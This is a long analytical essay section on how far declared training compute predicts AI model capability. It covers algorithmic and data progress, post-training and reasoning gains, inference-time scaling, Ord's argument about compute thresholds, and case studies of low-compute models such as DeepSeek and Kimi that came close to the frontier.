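If training efficiency had risen tenfold each year, it would have grown about a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' designs are not that different. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by training small models with and without individual innovations of the past decade, such as newer optimizers and ways of encoding word order.

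Most innovations helped only a little. The researchers found that the ones they tested improved training efficiency by less than a factor of 10 in total, and estimated that the untested ones added less than another factor of 10. Some gains also overlapped. Four changes to the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, improved efficiency by only 1.3 times when made together, although multiplying their separate gains had predicted 3.4 times.

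The important exception was the transformer, which replaced an older architecture called the LSTM around 2017. Its advantage grew with the size of the training run. At the smallest scales tested, around 10^15 FLOP, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM to reach the same loss, and at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP it needed 26 times less.

The other change whose benefit grows with scale is the switch from Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's. When the results are extrapolated to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, these two changes account for 91% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a total gain of 6,930 times from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.2 times a year. The 2024 study implied a gain of 22,000 times over the same period.

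This extrapolation depends on the trend continuing for at least five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, which used at most 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs. A simple power law through the figures of 6.3 and 26 has the gain growing as compute to the power 0.42, reaching about 14,000 times at 10^23 FLOP. If the true exponent above the tested range were 0.3, the gain would be only about 2,400 times. The team also found little earlier research on how to scale LSTMs well, and better settings might have narrowed the gap.

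Algorithmic gains that grow with scale can make algorithms seem to keep improving after they have stopped. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the example of a field that adopts the transformer in 2018 and then changes only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025, the 2024 study's method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though nobody had improved them in those years. The essay estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Chinchilla correction, total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Its author says they have no experience training language models.

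The yearly rate depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. The models' efficiency advantage over ordinary dense transformers stays at about twofold across the series.

A government's curve would be based on modern transformers, so it would already include their growing advantage over LSTMs. Correcting that curve with a rate measured from 2012 could count the same gain twice. But Epoch AI observes that models have recently become more capable without much growth in training compute, which gains from scale alone cannot explain.

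### How much comes from better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) argues that most of the gain credited to algorithms comes from better training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Beren attributes this to data that Alibaba chose or generated to teach the skills that benchmarks test, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. The essay relies mainly on experience in the field, and it proposes settling the question by training old and new model designs on old and new data, using the same compute.

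In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, researchers chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and switching recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. Changing both raised efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, much less than the 44 times expected from multiplying the two gains.

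The rate is low partly because the models were tiny, and some features of the newer recipes help only in large models or with long texts. The experiment also left out synthetic data and material written by paid experts, two of the main kinds of data Beren had in mind. Its result for data may not carry over to frontier models, because a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text and so benefits more from careful filtering.

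In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach is less convinced that data matters most. He studied a public competition to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. With the dataset and model size fixed, the compute required has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2019. The factor is about 2.2 when gains from better data and better use of data are included.

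Developers can now match GPT-2 on a common-sense test with perhaps 3 to 10 times less text. But OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and Gundlach thinks better data quality alone accounts for only a 2- to 4-fold reduction. He finds the case for the importance of better data stronger on specialized tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

If data explains much of the gain, the compute needed will fall at different yearly rates for different abilities. A developer that buys or generates thousands of programming exercises may greatly reduce the compute needed for programming ability without doing the same for biology. A rate measured on public benchmarks would then describe the skills that commercial developers pay to improve. A rival state might choose other skills, and its declared compute would not show which ones.

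### A forecast for September 2026

Scher and his critic each forecast how far catch-up would go in one year, starting from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. That model came out on September 29, 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. The critic predicted that by September 29, 2026, the least compute used to train a model that reached a score of 65 would be about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a thirteenth of DeepSeek's figure, with an 80% range of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with a range from a tenth of that to ten times that.

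DeepSeek's V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above both ranges. But the July 2026 version was also far more capable than V3.2-Exp, scoring about 9 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If each tenfold cut in compute lowers the score by about 12 points, DeepSeek could have used the same methods to match V3.2-Exp with roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is close to the critic's figure and inside both ranges.

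This only weakly supports the forecasts, because the smaller model is hypothetical. Post-training that worked well for V4-Flash might work less well on a model a sixth of the size. A proper test requires a real model with a reliable compute figure and a score on the same ten benchmarks.

### The error from an old curve

Suppose an analyst's curve accurately describes the methods of six months ago. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 10 each year, it falls by a factor of the square root of 10, or about 3.2, in six months. A rival's declared 10^25 FLOP would then be equivalent to about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP on the analyst's curve. The table shows the factor by which the analyst would underestimate effective compute for curves of other ages and other rates of decline.

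| Age of curve | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 50 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 | 7 |
| 1 year | 3 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 years | 9 | 100 | 2,500 |

At 12 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, a six-month-old curve would underestimate the rival's model by about 3 points if the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold a year, 6 points if it falls 10-fold, and 10 points if it falls 50-fold. As a cross-check, Ho and colleagues compared models that had used about the same compute and found a median gain of 0.4 capability units a year. That is about 5 ECI points over six months, though individual comparisons ranged from 1 to 19 points over the same period.

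For a six-month-old curve, the analyst can correct for age by multiplying the declared compute by 3.2, but the right multiplier is uncertain. Ho's 80% range, which should miss the true rate one time in five, is 2 to 50 times a year. Over six months, that range gives multipliers from 1.4 to 7, so the corrected figure could still be off by a factor of 2.2 in either direction, or about 4 ECI points. For a year-old curve, the error could reach a factor of 5, or about 8 points.

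Some ranges published for governments combine rates that measure different things. *The Closing Window* (2026), for example, gives a 3- to 60-fold fall in required compute each year. The lower figure comes from pre-training between 2012 and 2023, and the upper one from catch-up on recent benchmarks, including post-training. The more recent figures are a better guide to how quickly a rival could match today's best models, but they may already be too low, because OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen much faster since early 2026.

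A government can keep its curve current by testing new models and refitting the curve every few months, but it can include only models it has access to. If a rival's newest released model is six months behind its internal ones, even a newly refitted curve is six months out of date for judging the internal models.

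## Experiments on training after pre-training and on compute spent while answering

Two developers can start from the same pre-trained model and produce systems of very different ability. One might fine-tune it lightly to answer questions, while the other trains it at length to solve mathematics problems and write programs. Either developer can then let the finished model use more or less compute on each task. Post-training may add from about 1% to about 100% to the compute used in pre-training, and inference compute adds nothing to the training total. Even an exact declaration of training compute can therefore leave much of a model's ability uncertain.

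### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of an improvement is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply pre-training compute to get the same benefit without it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines it as C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the compute an unimproved model would need to match the improved model's score.

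Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 40% on a test, and fine-tuning raises its score to 50%. If the developer's other models gain 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a model without fine-tuning would need 10^(10/12), or about 6.8, times as much compute to score 50%, so the CEG is about 6.8. If the fine-tuning took 1% as much compute as pre-training, the declared total would rise by only 1%.

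Davidson and colleagues calculated gains from other researchers' results rather than running their own experiments. Most of the techniques they examined had a CEG above 5, and for many it was above 20. The table shows some of these techniques.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning compute, as a share of training | Inference cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
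| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.31% | 1 |

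Many of these figures are lower bounds. Toolformer, for example, has 6.7 billion parameters but beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, so its gain was more than 20-fold. A gain can also depend heavily on the test, as it did for InstructGPT. An analyst can't multiply the figures together, because Davidson and colleagues did not know how much the techniques would achieve in combination. They also did not know how the gains would change in larger models.

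### The gain from reasoning models

Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimated the gain from this training in OpenAI's early reasoning models. It fitted a curve relating training compute to GPQA Diamond scores for OpenAI's GPT models. On that curve, matching the score of o1 at its high setting would take about 9 times the training compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

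Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from. So declared compute would have risen by less than 20%, while effective compute on this test rose about ninefold.

The estimates ranged from 1 to 100 across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models. The central value was about 10, which is worth about 12 ECI points. Epoch AI also found that, after the first reasoning models appeared, the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

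The gain comes from both better training and longer answers. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that did and did not reason at length, and attributed roughly half of the gain to each factor. Because the factors multiply, a tenfold gain split equally would mean a little over threefold from each. Reasoning at length made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

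These estimates depend on guesses about which base model each reasoning model was built on. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. The tests also favor reasoning, because their answers are easy to check. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning seemed to help little with creative writing or with working out where a photograph was taken.

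An analyst who adds a tenfold gain for reasoning also risks counting it twice, because Ho's best guess of a tenfold yearly fall in required compute already includes post-training, as does any curve fitted to recent reasoning models.

### How reinforcement learning improves a model

Developers produce much of this gain with reinforcement learning. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, often 16, and a program checks the answers, giving a reward of 1 to each correct attempt and 0 to each wrong one. The training algorithm then subtracts the average reward from each reward. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely.

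If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of training therefore needs a pre-trained model that already sometimes succeeds.

The compute used for reinforcement learning has grown quickly. DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of it for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, or 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). For Grok 4, xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, but this does not seem to have improved the model's performance much, according to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025).

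### Can a developer forecast the returns?

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) looking for a scaling law for reinforcement learning. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share solved after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited training. M is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

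For example, suppose a model starts out solving 20% of the problems, its ceiling is 60%, M is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 2. After 10,000 GPU-hours of training, it solves 40%. Doubling the training to 20,000 GPU-hours raises this to 52%, but doubling it again adds less than 6 percentage points.

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and the results over the next 50,000 closely followed the forecast. On a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results well up to 45,000. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings within about 2 percentage points of each other.

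These forecasts extend only two or three times beyond the data, whereas the Delphi team forecast pre-training loss 300 times beyond its runs. Khatri and colleagues also tested mainly on problems held out from the training set, so their forecasts apply to problems very similar to those the model was trained on.

The ceiling depended on the training recipe. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, although the change mattered much less once the team made its other improvements. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings. An outsider who knew how much compute a rival used, but not these details, could not tell which curve the rival's training followed.

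A year later, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tried such forecasts on a wider range of tests. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted curves to its scores, and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average of all tests, but less reliable for coding and planning.

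A straight line against the logarithm of compute was often almost indistinguishable from the S-shaped curve over the first 200 steps. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, but the one trained on mathematics and code leveled off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. It was not possible to tell from the early results which would happen.

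Knowing how much reinforcement learning a rival did would also reveal little about its models' abilities in subjects outside the training. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that training on mathematics brought negligible gains in other subjects. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, one model's score rose and the other's fell on many other tests.

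Pre-training gives some guide to how much a model will gain from later training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess because the researchers could control all the data and check every move. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, a model's pre-training loss predicted its final score well. Models pre-trained on more games also improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

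In chess, loss predicted the results when the rest of the training recipe stayed fixed. OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss, but this doesn't contradict the chess finding because the two models had very different post-training.

A developer can therefore forecast how its own run will continue, at least on problems similar to those in training. Forecasting a large model's results from small models is harder. Shen and colleagues' law covers several model sizes, but none above 1 billion parameters, and they warn that a run must come close to its ceiling before anyone can estimate it reliably. Khatri and colleagues leave a law covering model size and pre-training compute to future work.

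### Ways to spend compute on an answer

After training, the owner can let the model reason longer before it answers, and can also have it attempt a problem many times and select one answer by a vote or an automatic check. A model with tools can work through hundreds of steps, running programs and correcting its mistakes, and can assign parts of a task to copies of itself.

Repeated attempts can turn a rare success into a likely one. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is:

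1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a p = 5% chance of being correct, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one correct answer, and fifty give 92%. The owner still has to recognize the correct answer, which is easy for a program with a test but harder for an essay. These figures also assume that attempts are independent, but attempts that share the same misunderstanding will fail together.

Letting a model attempt a problem many times can achieve part of what reinforcement learning does. Cheng and colleagues most often found that training raised the share of problems a model solved in one attempt but lowered the share it solved in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. The training made the model's usual methods more reliable and some rarer ones less so. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised both shares, from 3.8% to 9.9% in one attempt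 and from 34% to 51% in 1,024. On hard puzzles in the chess experiments, reinforcement learning brought out some correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

### Scores measured at different budgets

In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that success on its cybersecurity tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of tokens added about the same number of points.

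AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts such results into time horizons, meaning the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time.

| Model | Horizon with 2.5 million tokens per task | Horizon with 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The frontier in mid-2026 | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

With twenty times as many tokens, the same model could handle tasks six or seven times as long. If doubling the time horizon corresponds to 5 ECI points, a sevenfold increase corresponds to about 14 points, or roughly a year's progress at the frontier. The comparison is loose because the conversion comes from METR's software tasks, whereas AISI measured hacking tasks.

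The benefit varies widely between fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with much larger inference budgets than usual. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the usual budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
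| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

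Gains in software were small partly because the budgets were already large. Gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath sample contained only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when they did not.

AISI finds that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that would take a person an hour, and billions on one that would take a week. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model it tested completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens, so tests with small budgets may underestimate the newest models most.

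### One model, many levels of capability

The game of Go provides an extreme example. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the same trained network was rated 3,055, according to Ord. Its declared training compute would have been the same in both cases.

The owner of a language model can make a similar choice long after filing a declaration, and the cost of a single task is tiny compared with training. At about 2 FLOP for each of the 49 billion active parameters in DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and ignoring the extra cost of long texts, processing 50 million tokens takes:

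2 × (49 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^6) = 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP

V4-Pro's pre-training took about two million times as much compute. Forecasters therefore have to state a token budget per task, such as 2.5 million or 50 million, when predicting a rival model's ability. The owner may also add tools or fine-tune the model after the declaration, often using less than 1% of the original training compute.

### Ord's argument and the replies

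Toby Ord first argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this flexibility could undermine rules based on training compute. With enough inference compute, a model trained below a legal threshold might perform as well as one trained above it. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference compute. An owner could use an even larger multiple for a few important tasks.

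Ord also describes a way to make the improvement permanent. A developer could have a model use a lot of compute on each answer, train a new model to give equally good answers with less compute, and repeat the process. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, but as of October 2025 Ord knew of no laboratory that had done it successfully with language models.

He doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon compute thresholds. Models trained with more compute can also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be large. The returns from extra inference tend to level off, although developers keep finding ways to push that point further out.

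Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested the argument against public scores. At any given number of inference tokens, the best models trained with more compute scored higher. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for one order of magnitude less training, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

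At those rates, making up for a thousandfold shortfall in training would take between 3,000 and 16,000 times as much inference. Ord's figure of 10,000 is within that range, so he and Ruiloba Portilla roughly agree on the exchange rate, but they differ on how far it extends. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores leveled off in every period he examined, which makes a jump from 10^24 to 10^27 unlikely.

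He had little data, and most of the compute figures for closed models are estimates. He could not separate the effect of training compute from that of release date. He did not study letting a model make repeated attempts and selecting the best one, which could extend the gains. Newer models could also generally use more tokens before their scores leveled off.

Another reply to Ord is that running a model at this level on a large scale takes many chips, which other states may be able to count. Ord himself points out that if each task needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. At their rated speed, which chips don't reach in practice, 10,000 A100s could run V4-Pro on about 1.1 million tasks a day at 2.5 million tokens each, but only about 55,000 at 50 million tokens each.

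A chip count can therefore limit how much work a rival's model does, which matters if the rival wants to automate research or run thousands of cyberattacks at once. It limits what the model can do in a single task much less. The 50-million-token task above takes four to five chip-hours at rated speed, and even a thousand times that would occupy 10,000 chips for less than half an hour. Inference also doesn't need one large data center, as Ord notes, so a rival could spread the work over many smaller sites that are harder to monitor.

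## Case studies of models that came near the frontier with little compute

Some of the best-known AI models of 2025 and 2026 scored close to the leading American models with what appeared to be a tenth as much training compute. Each can be used to test how well training compute predicts ability, by comparing the model's scores with the forecast an analyst could have made from its compute shortly before its release.

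A simple rule for such a forecast starts from the highest-scoring American model for which Epoch AI lists training compute and subtracts 12 ECI points for each tenfold reduction in compute. It then adds one point for each month between the two releases, because a tenfold yearly fall in required compute is worth 12 points a year. This monthly correction makes the rule look more accurate than it should for older models, since Ho settled on the tenfold rate only in February 2026.

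### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion parameters on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The compute rule gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI lists almost the same figure, 3.4 × 10^24, and rates it "confident".

An analyst forecasting DeepSeek V3's score would have started from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024 and scores 130. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that Sonnet took about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train. V3 used about an eighth as much compute, which lowers the forecast to 119, and came out six months later, which raises it to 125. V3 scored 133. To forecast that score, the analyst would have had to assume that DeepSeek had used four to five times as much compute as it did.

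DeepSeek then trained V3's base model further with reinforcement learning and released the result, R1, in January 2025. Epoch AI puts R1's total at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about 18% more than V3's. The rule predicts a score of 127 for R1, which scored 139. That 12-point error is equivalent to a tenfold error in compute, about equal to Epoch AI's central estimate of the gain from early reasoning training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no such training. R1 scored six points higher than V3, although the rule predicts a gain of less than one point from 18% more compute.

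R1 became famous because it came close to OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, compares R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. An analyst who trusted both figures would have expected R1 to score about 12 points below o1, or 8 after allowing for the four months since o1's preview version. But *How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML programming benchmark, found that R1 passed several score levels on various tests 4.3 months after o1-preview became the first model to pass them.

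At the tenfold yearly rate, 4.3 months account for a factor of 2.3. DeepSeek would have had to be another four times as efficient as OpenAI to match o1-preview with a tenth of the compute. That conclusion depends on a weak estimate of o1's compute, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and spent little compute on post-training. If o1 took a third of the estimated compute, DeepSeek's remaining advantage shrinks to about 1.5 times. Ho also warns that many people have exaggerated how cheap R1 was.

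### Smaller models distilled from R1

DeepSeek also used text written by R1 to fine-tune several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table gives their scores, as Epoch AI lists them, on GPQA Diamond, MATH and AIME, a harder mathematics competition for school students. The compute figures for the Qwen models assume 18 trillion training tokens for every size, the number implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Qwen2.5-72B.

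| Model | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 7.6 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

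Distillation itself takes very little compute. Ho notes that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9), or about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 0.02% of its pre-training. Generating the text with R1 takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP more. The distillation would not have changed a forecast from compute unless the declaration also counted R1's own training.

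How much distillation reduces the compute needed depends on the test. Ho estimates that the distilled models matched the scores of ordinary models with several times less pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond, but with orders of magnitude less on MATH. The 7-billion-parameter model came within 5 points of R1 on MATH with about a fifth of the compute, but it was 22 points behind on GPQA Diamond. Even so, its GPQA Diamond score of 49% was much higher than its compute would suggest. Denain had found that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing, which would give about 25%.

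The difference is partly because MATH had become too easy to separate strong models. On AIME, the same 7-billion-parameter model was 24 points behind R1, so small models don't learn all mathematical skills equally well. Knowledge probably matters too, because a small model can store fewer of the scientific facts that GPQA Diamond requires. Ho observes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which he takes to be distilled, often recall knowledge less well than the originals.

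The largest distilled model also saved little compute despite its smaller size. It has 32 billion parameters and uses all of them on each token, so training it took almost as much compute as training R1. It scored lower than R1 on every test in the table.

Ho found only rough evidence from wider sets of tests. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training recipe, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper bound on the gain from distillation in this case. His other example is GPT-5 mini, which probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5. Human voters preferred GPT-5's answers only about 56% of the time, and the smaller model is about 4 points behind on the ECI. Ho infers from such cases that distillation might reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold.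 He would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range.

### Open models of 2025 and 2026

Many strong Chinese models with downloadable weights followed R1. The next table applies the forecasting rule to five of them and to Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which used about the same compute as some of the others but never came near the frontier. The forecast for Llama 4 Scout starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, ECI 142), and the others start from GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, ECI 150). The compute figures and scores are from Epoch AI, except the compute for the two V4 models, which comes from DeepSeek's published parameter and token counts.

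| Model | Developer | Release | Compute (FLOP) | Forecast ECI | Actual ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 133 | 131 | −2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 139 | 146 | +7 |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu AI | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 140 | 145 | +5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 142 | 148 | +6 |
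| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 148 | 149 | +1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (July version) | DeepSeek | July 2026 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 144 | 154 | +10 |

The rule underestimated all five Chinese models by 1 to 10 points. Without the monthly correction, it would have underestimated them by 9 to 21 points. So ordinary progress since GPT-5 accounts for most of what looks like exceptional efficiency in these models, although V4-Flash did much better than that progress would explain.

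These models are in the table because they did well, so the forecast errors for them aren't representative of those an analyst would make on a randomly chosen rival model. For example, an analyst who had learned from R1 to add 12 points to every forecast for a low-compute model would have overestimated Llama 4 Scout by 14 points.

The choice of starting model matters just as much. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which scored 147 in July 2025. Six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with about 1/86 of that compute. Starting from Grok 4, the rule would have predicted a score of about 130 for Kimi K2.5, 18 points too low. Ho thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. If so, the gap reflects xAI's methods more than Moonshot's.

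GPT-5 is a better starting point, but its compute is also a speculative estimate. If OpenAI used a third of the estimated compute, the forecasts in the table would rise by almost 6 points, which would remove most of the errors for Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5. If it used three times the estimate, those errors would roughly double. An exact declaration from the rival would not have reduced this uncertainty, which is in the analyst's own reference point. A government could reduce it by requiring domestic developers to report their compute.

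The test is impossible for several newer models. Epoch AI, for example, lists no training compute for Kimi K2.6, which scored 152 in April 2026, or for GLM-5.1, which scored 150.

### How many months behind

When compute figures are missing, an analyst can still measure how much later a model reached the same scores as the leading models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two averages cover different groups, since some Chinese models are closed and some open models are American.

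In August 2026, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 had reached frontier-level performance. The gap between open and closed models seemed to have narrowed to nothing, but closed models kept improving, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next month.

Open models lag closed ones by less on public benchmarks than on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. *How far behind are open models?* used eight private and nine public benchmarks. It divided each into score levels, usually 5 points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each level. In the spring of 2026 the lag was 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The lag had been shortest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

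| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, ECI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Open and closed models, ECI | From January 2026 | 4 months |
| Open and closed models, public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Open and closed models, private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

The private-test comparison suggests that developers of open models may let some test material into their training data or tune their models to the public tests. It predicts an even wider gap on real work because large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, though it describes this last point as speculation.

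Some features of the comparison exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and faulty hosting can lower a model's scores. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems, which may have helped its models pass some levels early. The method also counts old gaps, so if Kimi K2.5 is the first open model to pass a level that a closed model passed ten months earlier, the team records a ten-month gap, even if Kimi K2.5 is closer to the frontier than that.

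The difference between private and public tests is about four months. The frontier has recently advanced by about 14 ECI points a year, so four months are worth roughly 5 points. The ECI draws heavily on public tests. If those tests overstate the capabilities of Chinese models by close to 5 points, the apparent advantage of Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 over the forecast in the previous table mostly disappears.

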